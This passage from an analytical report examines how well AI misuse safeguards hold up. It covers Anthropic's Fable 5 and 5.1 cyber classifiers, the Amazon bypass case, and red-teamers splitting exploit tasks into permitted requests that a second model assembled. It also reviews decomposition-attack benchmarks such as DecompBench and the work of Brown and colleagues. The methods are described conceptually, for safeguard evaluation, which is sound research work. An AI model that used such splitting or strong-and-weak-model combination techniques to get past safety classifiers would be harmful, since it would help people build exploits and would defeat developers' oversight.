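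The tasks were also mostly simple. Some involved little more than encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic called the tasks unrepresentative of real cyber use. For this reason, it does not regard the remaining 5% as a sign of serious weakness. It adds that it had seen no successful jailbreak of the production system on more complex and realistic tasks. Anthropic did not say how often the agent split a task, so the result is only indirect evidence about splitting. Testers examined splitting more closely on Fable 5.1.

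### Flagged episodes and completed tasks

The 5% and the 99.3% on ExploitBench count different things, so they can't be combined to calculate how much evasion weakens the classifiers. Taking the 5% to mean that the safeguards stopped 95% of attacks, and subtracting that from 99.3%, gives a meaningless difference of about four percentage points.

The ExploitBench figure counts episodes with at least one flag, while the automated test counts completed tasks. A flag does not end the attempt in the automated test, so an agent that finishes the task has succeeded even if the classifiers blocked it thirty times along the way. The agent has failed if the classifiers let nine harmful steps through and permanently block the tenth.

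Retries alone could account for the gap. Suppose the agent makes $k$ independent attempts at a task and each gets past the classifiers with probability $m$. It completes the task with probability

$$1-(1-m)^k.$$

If this equals 5% and the agent made one attempt per task, $m$ is 5% and the classifiers catch 95% of attempts. With ten attempts per task, $m$ is about 0.5% and they catch 99.5%, slightly more than on ExploitBench. With fifty, they catch 99.9%. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts the agent made, so recall per attempt could be above or below the benchmark figure.

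The tasks differ as well. Writing a V8 exploit is long, specialised work that gives the classifiers many chances to detect it, while encrypting files on a remote server can look like ordinary administration. To measure how evasion affects completion rates, Anthropic would have to run the same tasks on Fable 5 twice, once asking openly and once using the automated attacker. It published only the results with the attacker.

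### The Amazon report

Two days after Fable 5's public release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon had already notified Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

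Sources disagree about what the report demonstrated. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow bypass that had revealed a few minor flaws, all already known.

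Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and found that many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked as part of their safety margin.

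Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who founded the security company Luta Security, largely agreed after Anthropic shared the report with her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws planted in it. She considered the model's behaviour ordinary defensive work, and thought no developer could block it without making the model worse for defenders.

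This is good evidence of what the report showed, but weaker evidence of what the technique could do. If weaker models can find the same flaws, the flaws were fairly easy to find, but the technique might still work on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Those are the flaws that Anthropic's policy is meant to keep Fable 5 from finding, and Anthropic published no test of the technique on them. Testing on known targets can therefore make a bypass look less serious than it is, just as it can make a classifier look more reliable than it is.

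Whether the case was a miss depends on the policy. In its July post on the cyber safeguards, Anthropic classes finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk dual use. It expects to allow many such requests but still blocks a large fraction of them. If this work counts as harmful, Amazon exposed a gap in recall, but if it counts as harmless, the classifiers correctly let it through.

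### The patch and its 99%

Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, a few days after restoring Mythos 5 to about 100 organisations. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

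The new figure, 99%, is again a score on a known case. Amazon's report described a technique, Anthropic trained a classifier to block it, and the figure measures how often the classifier does so. This is the right test of the fix, since a classifier that failed on the original technique would be useless. But it is a partly circular estimate of how the classifier will handle the next technique, because the same report shaped both the training and the test.

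Anthropic does not say how many trials it ran or how much they varied. If it tested on variations it had kept out of training, the 99% would at least show that the patch covers more than the exact prompts in the report. A better test would give the patched system to people who know the old technique and measure how long they take to find a new one.

### Effort as a measure

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute tracks how long its red-teamers take to find a universal jailbreak. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models. According to the UK government, every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

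Measuring the effort needed to break a safeguard has an advantage over measuring recall, because attackers respond to how much work an attack takes. A safeguard that takes a skilled team a week to break may put off most criminals, even if the team always succeeds. Recall on a fixed set of attacks does not measure how much work an attacker would need to find one that gets through.

But a thousand hours of short attempts without an API are not equivalent to a thousand hours of expert work with automated tools. A test that ends without a jailbreak also gives only a lower bound on the effort required. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. The institute's caveats rule out ranking the two models' safeguards by the time it spent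 testing them, though the results may suggest that Fable 5 was better protected.

Breaking a safeguard the first time can also take far more work than breaking it again. If a team spends a week on a jailbreak and publishes it, the next attacker may need only minutes. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks therefore scores how hard it is to obtain the technique separately from how much work it takes to mount an attack with it. It also scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many kinds of task it works on.

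Anthropic puts a jailbreak in the lowest band if it adds nothing to what existing tools can do, however easy it is to use. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the finding presumably belongs in that band. The same jailbreak's rating can change over time because Anthropic measures the gain against the tools available at the time.

Testers also have to check which model gave the answer. SecurityWeek reports that after someone publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic found that some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5. Since flagged requests to Fable 5 usually go to Opus 4.8, a harmful answer can appear even when the classifier has worked as intended.

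### How far the benchmark score overstated protection

The 99.3% figure was a poor guide to short requests. The UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to get answers to harmful single questions, and ExploitBench could not have revealed this weakness because its episodes are long. It could not have revealed the Amazon technique either. Fable 5 had the same near-perfect score while the technique worked, and fixing the weakness it exploited could have raised that score by at most 0.7 points.

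The case for overstatement is weaker for long attacks. No tester had reliably taken Fable 5 through a complete long task by the time of its release, and the clearest counterexample, the Firefox exploit, took specialists days and involved a substitute model. But the institute was still making progress, so the lack of reliable success may be due as much to the length of the testing as to the safeguards.

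The 99.3% figure therefore does not measure the share of determined attackers that Fable 5 would stop. These tests do not measure it either, because none sampled real attackers and most used tasks that Anthropic had chosen. But they show that experts could get past safeguards that had almost perfect coverage, most easily when they wanted a short answer.

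## Claude Fable 5.1: full recall on an internal test, and tasks split by red teamers

Anthropic reports an apparently perfect score on a coverage test of the cyber safeguards in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. The card also describes how red-teamers obtained four working exploits with the model's help by splitting the tasks into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Whether the classifiers missed anything in those sessions depends on whether one counts harmful requests or harmful projects.

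The underlying model is also better at hacking than its predecessor. With safeguards off, it wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials (98.0%) on the Firefox evaluation, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. Anthropic uses the same argument as for Fable 5 to conclude that the guarded model gives no uplift over Opus 4.8. But the unguarded model now leads Opus 4.8 by 89.2 percentage points on the Firefox evaluation, up from 79.6 for Mythos 5, so an attacker who evades the classifiers gains more than before.

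### A test with no misses

The coverage test consists of harmful examples from each category of cyber work that Fable 5.1 blocks for the general public. The categories come from the two most dangerous bands of Anthropic's policy, prohibited use and high-risk dual use. Anthropic's examples of high-risk dual use include penetration testing, password attacks and moving from one compromised machine to another. Anthropic blocks these categories because it considers the skills involved more useful to attackers than to defenders. For the same reason, Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs.

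Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, which presumably means they flagged all or nearly all of the examples. A saturated test can no longer measure improvement because scores are already at or near the maximum.

A saturated test can still show that another system is worse, but it can't rank two systems that both get full marks. Suppose one classifier would catch 99.9% of similar examples and another would catch 98%. On a test of 50 independent examples, the first would get a perfect score 95% of the time and the second 36% of the time. If both did, the test wouldn't show that the second misses twenty times as many attacks. A larger test would separate these two, but adding easy examples can't separate classifiers that differ only on hard ones.

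A perfect score also leaves no misses to study. When a classifier fails on particular examples, its developers can find out what those examples have in common and train on more like them. After a perfect score, they know only that any remaining weaknesses involve cases the test doesn't cover.

Anthropic does not publish the number of examples, which determines how much a perfect score is worth even on its own terms. If a classifier flags all of $n$ independent examples, the 95% lower confidence bound on its recall is

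$$0.05^{1/n} \approx 1 - \frac{3}{n}.$$

The bound is about 94% for 50 examples, 99.4% for 500 and 99.94% for 5,000. Near-duplicates among the examples would lower it, as repeated attempts at the same flaw did on ExploitBench.

Anthropic also does not say where the examples came from or whether it kept them out of the classifiers' training data. For two neighbouring tests in the same card, it says the examples came from its own users' traffic. If the test examples here came from the same pool as the training data, near-perfect recall is expected and the test is circular in the strict sense. The result is much more impressive if another team wrote the examples independently. It is also unclear whether an example is a single request or a whole session, which matters a great deal for split tasks.

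Anthropic (2026) describes a more informative test on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its safety results. It gave its models 61 harmful cyber requests, such as requests to write malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, and ran each request ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6% of the harmful requests, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3%, Sonnet 5.5 refused 85.2% and Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5%. Because the number of requests is public, readers can work out that the gap between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 is about 11 requests, while the gap between Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 is about half a request and probably means nothing. The permitted requests would expose a model that refuses everything, and Haiku 5.5 helped with 98.9% of them.

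These figures measure the models' own refusals, with no classifiers running, so they aren't comparable with the recall figure. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1, failed to refuse 11.5% of the harmful requests, and the classifiers have to catch those. Flagging a request that the model would have refused anyway raises recall but adds hardly any protection. Recall would be more informative if it were calculated only on the requests that the model doesn't refuse. It would also probably be below 100%, so the test could still show improvement.

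### Eleven candidate breaks

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. Each task required reproducing an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability. Anthropic says the testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. Trajectory Labs had earlier got a Firefox exploit out of Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, so this looks like an improvement, although both the model and the safeguards had changed.

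The testers did report 11 candidate breaks, on four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and sorted them as follows.

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Finding and patching a vulnerability, which the policy permits | 1 |
| Task split into permitted requests, no working exploit | 6 |
| Task split into permitted requests, working exploit with a second model's help | 4 |

In the ten split sessions, every request looked defensive or educational on its own. The testers never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall objective. When they did state the objective, the safeguards blocked the request.

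All four working exploits depended on a second, less capable model. In three sessions, that model assembled the exploit from material Fable 5.1 had written. The fourth session concerned Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging library. Fable 5.1 contributed more in that session, but the second model still wrote the part that aimed the attack at the target. According to Anthropic, every successful approach was specific to its task and took a lot of manual work. The 74 hours of testing averaged about 18 hours per exploit, including time spent on failures.

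The ten sessions are the ones the testers considered worth reporting, so four out of ten is not the success rate of splitting. Anthropic doesn't say how many other splitting attempts the classifiers blocked or the testers abandoned. The sessions show that the method can work against these safeguards, but not how often it does.

The other outside teams achieved less. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts, some automated and some manual, and got nothing that could be turned into a weapon. The security company Gray Swan wrote its own tasks and ran an automated attacker on them. In 24 scenarios, each with one file of vulnerable code, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but never to produce a working exploit. The attacker also tried to extract information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and succeeded on two of the dual-use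 ones.

Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5 for Anthropic's own automated attacker. Anthropic had removed two tasks, added seven and changed the grading since the Fable 5 card, so it retested Fable 5 for the comparison. The earlier 5% figure for Fable 5 came from the old version of the test and isn't comparable with the new results.

### Requests or projects

Anthropic's classification of the ten sessions implies that the classifiers made no mistake. The classifiers are supposed to block requests in certain categories, and by that classification none of these requests belonged to them. Counting the sessions as errors would then penalise the classifiers for following the policy.

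The opposing view is that the safeguards exist to stop people from using Fable 5.1 to build exploits, and people have done so four times. The attacker doesn't care whether each request was permissible. Anthropic's automated test also judges the outcome, using a program to check whether the attacker achieved its goal. The claim that Fable 5.1 provides no uplift is also about what attackers can accomplish with it.

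The choice between these views can change recall a lot. In an invented example, 90 attackers each make one openly harmful request, and the classifier flags all 90 requests. Another ten attackers each split a project into 20 permitted requests, and the classifier flags none of them.

| Unit of counting | Harmful cases | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 90 | 90 | 100% |
| Project | 100 | 90 | 90% |

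The 200 permitted requests do not lower recall per request because recall is measured only over harmful cases, and these count as harmless cases that the classifier handled correctly. If the examples in Anthropic's coverage test are single requests labeled according to the policy, the test could not contain a miss of this kind, so the perfect score is consistent with the four exploits.

Counting requests also makes the obvious fix look like a mistake. If the developer retrained the classifier to flag one request in each of the ten split projects, it would catch all 100 attackers. But measured per request, recall would stay at 100% and the false-positive rate would rise from zero to 5%.

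However, there is a good argument for the first view. Suppose an attacker's split requests are exactly the ones that ordinary developers send. A classifier that sees one request at a time must treat the two groups alike, so its recall on those requests equals its false-positive rate at any threshold. It can catch 80% of the attacker's requests only by blocking 80% of the developers' too. Since attackers are rare, nearly everyone it blocks will be harmless. Retraining can't change this, because the individual requests don't contain the information needed to tell the groups apart.

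Counting projects is hard because it requires deciding how much help is too much. A person writing ransomware might ask the model how to sort a list in Python. Answering would help a harmful project, but hardly anyone would call it a failure of the safeguards. A useful count of missed projects therefore needs some measure of how much the model's answers contributed.

The classifiers seem to have worked as designed, but their design left a gap. Recall per request is the right figure for checking whether a classifier enforces its policy. Estimating how many attackers the safeguards stop requires recall per project, which Anthropic did not publish for Fable 5.1. Anthropic also monitors and investigates use after the fact, which might have exposed some of these projects, but it doesn't say whether this would have caught the ten sessions.

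The policy also affects how Anthropic reads the other results. Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to write inputs that demonstrate vulnerabilities, and Anthropic notes that its current policy permits this. That may well be sensible, since defenders need such inputs to confirm that a flaw is real. But because the policy determines what counts as a miss, a developer can reduce recorded misses by permitting more, without making any attack harder. Comparisons between models are more reliable when they use the same list of harmful outcomes for each.

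### What a weaker model could do alone

Anthropic responds that less capable models would probably do about as well on the four exploits unaided. If so, the attackers gained little or nothing from Fable 5.1, and the sessions resemble the Python question more than a serious failure.

This is plausible because the vulnerabilities were public, and every recent model's training data presumably includes years of writing about Log4Shell. The second model also supplied what Anthropic calls the critical weaponization steps, so it might well have been able to write the generic material too. The testers' job was to attack Fable 5.1, so their use of it isn't evidence that they needed it.

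But Anthropic states this as an expectation and reports no test of it. A model that can assemble an exploit from working components may not be able to write working components itself. Anthropic also doesn't name the second model, so outsiders can't check. It would matter whether it was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, or a commercial model with its own classifiers.

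Anthropic ran a comparison of this sort after the Amazon report on Fable 5, and every model it tried could reproduce Fable 5's one exploit demonstration. But reproducing a single easy demonstration is weak evidence that a model can build complete exploits, which is harder.

For the split tasks, the quantity to measure is

$$U = p_{\text{with Fable}} - p_{\text{without}},$$

where $p_{\text{with Fable}}$ is the chance that someone completes a task using the weaker model and Fable 5.1's permitted answers, and $p_{\text{without}}$ is the chance of completing it with weaker models only. In the second condition, another copy of the weaker model should answer the requests that Fable 5.1 would have answered. Otherwise the first group might do better just because splitting a task helps, whichever model does the work. Both groups need equally skilled testers, the same number of hours and tasks that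 they haven't solved before.

A version requiring less work would start from the four successful sessions. The testers could replace Fable 5.1's answers with a weaker model's answers to the same requests and see whether the second model still produces a working exploit. They would also have to repeat the sessions with Fable 5.1, because sessions chosen for their success will include some that succeeded by luck. Comparing only the original successes with new attempts using the weaker model would exaggerate Fable 5.1's contribution.

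Four sessions are too few in any case. If Fable 5.1's help raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, a conventional experiment would need about 20 independent attempts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and nearly 100 per group if the rise were from 40% to 60%. The tasks must also be hard enough to show uplift. If the weaker model alone succeeds 95% of the time on old, well-documented flaws, Fable 5.1's help can add at most five percentage points, even if it would be decisive on new flaws. Some of the targets should therefore be flaws that are in no model's training data.

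The result would largely determine how serious these sessions are on Anthropic's jailbreak scale, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. The sessions score low for breadth, since each approach worked on one task, and they took substantial effort, so the remaining question is capability gain. Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but its example of one is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and effective on many tasks. That finding is compatible with skilled people building exploits one at a time.

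Anthropic would also need to repeat the comparison as its models improve, because a stronger model may give more useful answers to the same permitted requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. Opus 5.5's safeguards enforce the same policy as Opus 5's. The card's summary describes them as about as robust as Fable 5.1's and again reports no critical-severity jailbreak, but it gives no recall figure and mentions no change to the coverage test. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public in November, again with strong cyber safeguards. Even if weaker models could have matched everything Fable 5.1 contributed to the four exploits, that would not show whether they could match what either newer model would contribute.

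## Two benchmarks of harmful tasks split into harmless-looking parts

The red-teamers who got exploits out of Claude Fable 5.1 split their tasks by hand, and Anthropic did not publish how often the method failed. Two public benchmarks test splitting more systematically. Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (June 2025) uses multiple-choice questions about biology and hacking, and DecompBench (June 2026) uses computer tasks for AI agents. On both, the most cautious models refuse nearly all the harmful tasks when they see them whole, but help with many when they see them in parts. The implications for a misuse classifier's recall depend partly on how the researchers chose the tasks and wrote the parts.

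### Combining a strong model with a weak one

A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and then combines the answers. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued, without running an experiment, that any filter that judges outputs one at a time is vulnerable to this attack. In their example, someone could build ransomware by requesting its functions, which can each be harmless, in separate conversations.

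*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) turned the idea into a working attack by adding a second model. Many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. The attacker gives the hard part to a strong, well-guarded model and the easy part to a weak model that rarely refuses. The strong model never produces anything harmful, so a classifier that monitors only that model may flag nothing.

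In one experiment, the goal was to write programs with deliberately planted security flaws. Claude 3 Opus, the strong model, refused and scored 0%. Llama 2 70B, the weak model, scored 2.0% in a single attempt and 3.3% when it did both parts of the split task itself. When Opus wrote a secure program and Llama added the flaw, they succeeded 42.7% of the time. The 3.3% is an important control because it shows that splitting the task achieved little without Opus.

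This pair had the largest gain. Mistral 7B, another weak model, already scored 24.3% alone and reached 49.7% with Opus. GPT-4 graded the programs, so the figures are rough, and all the models are now obsolete. But the Fable 5.1 testers divided the work in much the same way about two years later.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, coined the term "decomposition attacks" and measured how often a guard model, a language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, flagged them. They chose biology and chemistry questions that the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged when given them whole. A small language model then replaced each question with a series of narrower ones, typically about six. Llama Guard checked these questions and their answers, and raised between 0.03 and 0.34 flags per attack on average, depending on the subject and the model doing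 the splitting. Even at 0.34, at least 66% of attacks must have raised no flags, since each flagged attack raises at least one.

### Questions that strong models refuse

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) argues that existing misuse datasets cannot test a defence against splitting. In some, the tasks are easy enough to solve with a web search or a weak open model, so an attacker gains nothing from using a strong one. Others contain questions that strong models rarely refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. If a model answers a question asked openly, an attacker has no reason to split it, and a defence that lets the parts through has not failed. The same objection applies to the 2024 experiment with Llama Guard, which also used WMDP questions.

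Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous, and put the results through three filters. Several strong models willing to answer such questions had to agree on the answer, as a rough check that it was correct. A Claude model had to refuse the question. Finally, weaker open models had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs. Of several thousand candidates (4,800 according to the paper's main text, 7,500 according to its appendix), 50 biology questions passed all three. A similar process produced 15 cybersecurity questions.

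In the attack, the weak model Qwen2.5-7B split each question into parts, a strong model answered the parts, and Qwen used those answers to choose an option. The table shows the percentage of biology questions answered correctly, counting refusals as wrong. The last column shows results for an improved attack, in which Qwen was given extra training in splitting harmless questions.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into parts |
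|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

Splitting was most useful against GPT-5, which refused almost everything and resisted the jailbreaks well. It made little difference with o3-mini, which answered most of the questions anyway.

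Brown and colleagues summarise the gain as nearly 50%, which matches the rise for GPT-5, but most of that rise is not extra knowledge for the attacker. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and GPT-5 initially scored lower only because it refused. In a control run without any strong model, Qwen split the questions, answered the parts and combined the answers itself, and scored 28% to 33%. GPT-5's answers therefore seem to have added about 20 percentage points, and GPT-4o's about 40.

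The gain also depends on what the attacker already has. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, answered 73% of the questions both alone and with GPT-5's help. Open models have improved since then, so these 50 questions probably no longer measure much uplift.

GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42.0%, so many of the parts evidently didn't pass as harmless. The attack still worked because a few answers were often enough to narrow down the options.

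The gain was smaller on the cybersecurity questions. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the models refusing far fewer of them even without splitting, which left less room for improvement. With only 15 questions, one answer changes the score by almost seven percentage points, so this result is much less precise than the one for biology.

### Harmful tasks for agents

Answering a multiple-choice question is very different from carrying out an attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, which tests whether agents will carry out a harmful task when it is split into harmless-looking parts. It has 253 tasks in a simulated workplace with a database, a code repository, file storage and a chat service.

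Many harmful tasks don't split into harmless-looking steps because some step gives away the purpose, so Kothamasu and colleagues designed theirs to be splittable. They catalogued 335 neutral actions, such as querying a database or posting a message, and wrote 101 attack outlines by hand, each a graph showing which steps depend on which. Software filled in the steps with actions from the catalogue. GPT-4o then wrote a description of each task that stated only its goal, and the researchers checked every task.

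Financial crime and tampering with audit records make up nearly half of the benchmark. Much of the benchmark resembles fraud or sabotage by an employee, so it is less informative about writing exploits.

GPT-4o also split the tasks. Given a harmful task and a description of the workplace, it produced three to nine subtasks, with a mean of six. The agent received each subtask in a new conversation, so only the changes it had made to the simulated systems carried over. A task counted as a success if the agent met every condition on a checklist, and a program checked about three quarters of the conditions. A split task counted as refused if the agent refused any of its subtasks.

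| Agent | Refused, whole (%) | Refused, split (%) | Completed, whole (%) | Completed, split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

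Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused the most split tasks and completed fewer than the smaller Claude and GPT models. Refusals don't explain most of that difference. Across all seven agents, at most 32% of the unfinished split tasks involved a refusal, and in the rest the agent made mistakes. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the two stronger models' lower completion rates to overthinking.

The benchmark lacks the control that Brown and colleagues ran. A small Llama model with its refusals removed completed none of the whole tasks, which Kothamasu and colleagues take as evidence that an attacker needs a stronger model. But they didn't try that model on the subtasks, which are easier. The open model Qwen3-Coder-30B completed 32% of the split tasks. GPT-5 mini's rise from 0% to 68% therefore overstates how much GPT-5 mini adds for an attacker who could split the work and use an open model instead.

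The table also records refusals, not classifier flags. It shows that a safeguard can respond well to a whole task and poorly to its parts, but not how large the difference would be for a particular classifier.

### What splitting does to recall

Suppose a classifier flags a whole task with probability $p$, and flags each of its $n$ parts with probability $q$. If a single flag stops the attack and the flags are independent, the whole task gets through with probability $1-p$, and the split version with probability $(1-q)^n$. Splitting helps the attacker only if

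$$q < 1-(1-p)^{1/n}.$$

A classifier with a recall of 0.99 on whole tasks misses 1% of them. If the attacker splits each task into six parts and the classifier flags each part with probability 0.5, about 1.6% of tasks get through with no part flagged, so splitting hardly helps. If the probability per part is 0.05, 74% get through. Splitting makes no difference when the probability per part is about 0.54 for six parts, 0.78 for three, or 0.40 for nine. This threshold falls as the number of parts rises because each extra part gives the classifier another chance to flag the task.

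A classifier can therefore do much worse on parts than on whole tasks and still stop most split attacks. Its recall on whole tasks doesn't show whether it stops them, because a classifier with $p=0.99$ could have almost any value of $q$.

The experiments suggest that $q$ can be very low. Llama Guard's highest average was 0.34 flags over about six questions, or roughly 0.06 per question. If Claude Opus 5 refused each DecompBench subtask independently of the others, its 14.6% refusal rate per task would mean that it refused under 3% of subtasks.

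The independence assumption favors the defender. If a classifier misses one part because of how the attacker disguised it, it will probably miss the others too. Suppose that half of all attackers write clumsy parts, which the classifier flags with probability 0.9 each, and half write careful ones, which it flags with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but about 27% of six-part attacks get through, compared with 1.6% under independence. Almost all of those come from the careful attackers. Splitting can therefore help the attacker even when the average flag rate per part is above 0.54.

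The formula also assumes that the attacker needs every part. In Brown and colleagues' test, GPT-5 declined more than half of the parts and still helped. If any three of six parts were enough and each flag blocked only the flagged part, an attacker facing a flag rate of 0.5 would succeed about 66% of the time. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether a flag blocks one reply or closes the account.

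However, an attacker gets somewhat worse help by splitting a task. Brown and colleagues found that splitting gave worse results than asking directly on ordinary WMDP questions, which the model would answer anyway. This loss of quality lowers the break-even flag rate only slightly when the classifier is good at catching whole tasks. If splitting halved the value of the help, the break-even rate for six parts would fall from 0.54 to 0.48.

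### Parts that guards already miss

Kothamasu and colleagues gave the 1,522 subtasks in DecompBench to three guard models (Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian), one at a time and without the task each came from. The guards labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of the subtasks harmless. The researchers present this as evidence that the subtasks are harmless in isolation. Someone testing the guards could instead count every subtask as harmful, because it comes from a harmful task, and read the same result as a recall of about 3%. A human annotator who checked 150 subtasks agreed with the guards on 95% to 99% of them. This supports the researchers' reading, at least for a judge who sees only one subtask.

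A recall of 3% would be a poor estimate of how the guards handle split attacks in general, because the researchers instructed GPT-4o to get past safeguards by making each subtask look harmless to a safety-trained model reading it alone. They used the guards only to check the finished benchmark, not to filter it. But subtasks written to satisfy one safety-trained model will probably satisfy guards that learned from similar examples.

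Filtering the parts with a guard would make more of the low score a result of how the benchmark was built. In an invented example, guards A and B each flag 20% of the parts that a splitter writes. They have learned similar things, so B flags 70% of the parts that A flags but only 7.5% of the rest. If the researchers keep only the parts that A passes, A's recall on the benchmark is zero, and B's falls from 20% to 7.5%. If each attack has six parts and B's chance of flagging each one is independent, B would flag at least one part in 37% of attacks on the filtered benchmark, compared with 74% on the original. This is circular, like testing a classifier on its own training data, but it makes the score too low instead of too high.

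Selection can also distort the results for whole tasks. Brown and colleagues kept only questions that Claude models refused, which largely explains the low scores for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet under direct questioning. GPT-5 was not used to select the questions, so its score of 1.3% is better evidence that a cautious model recognises them. If a benchmark keeps whole tasks that a safeguard catches and parts that it misses, the safeguard's detection rates for the two will differ more than they would on unselected attacks.

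A good argument for selecting parts this way is that attackers do it too. Someone who has worked hard to get past similar guards will send the parts that got through, so a score on selected parts may be about right for that person. The score is too pessimistic for someone who splits up a task without thinking about classifiers, or only because the work comes in stages. The Fable 5.1 testers were clearly in the first group. To cover both groups, researchers could publish recall on everything the splitter wrote before filtering, alongside recall on the parts that passed the filter.

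### When a part is identical to an honest request

Some low scores on parts reflect weak guards, which better training could fix. Others occur because a classifier that sees only one request cannot flag an attacker's part without also flagging an honest user's identical request, the same limit that arose with Fable 5.1's split sessions.

Because of this limit, a classifier that reaches the break-even flag rate of 0.54 on parts that match honest requests would also have to block 54% of those honest requests. If the developer is willing to block only 1% of them, the classifier can flag only 1% of the attacker's parts, and a six-part attack gets through about 94% of the time.

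In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of the limit and test it on programming tasks. They split 91 harmful tasks into requests for 365 pieces of functionality and generated 11,393 requests for the same functionality in harmless contexts. On held-out tasks, Granite Guardian's AUC for distinguishing the attack requests from those in harmless contexts was 0.4987, where 0.5 is guessing.

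A simple classifier based on words and letter sequences at first appeared to do far better than Granite Guardian, with an AUC of 0.9999 compared with 0.66. No classifier should have been able to pass this test, but the honest requests all began with the same 162 characters, accidentally left over from the way the researchers had generated them, and the attack parts did not. When Sun and colleagues deleted that passage, the simple classifier's AUC fell to 0.4889.

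The simple classifier still separated requests for the relevant functionality from unrelated traffic, with an AUC of 0.986. But it couldn't tell which requests belonged to an attack, because the text no longer contained that information.

Most real attacks probably combine common requests with unusual ones. A request for a general-purpose function may match thousands of honest requests, while an instruction to change a particular entry in an audit log matches few. The limit applies fully to common requests but only weakly to unusual ones, so a classifier may still catch an attack through its most unusual part. DecompBench can't be used to measure how often this would happen at an acceptable false-positive rate, because it has no matching set of subtasks from honest projects.

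### Remembering earlier requests

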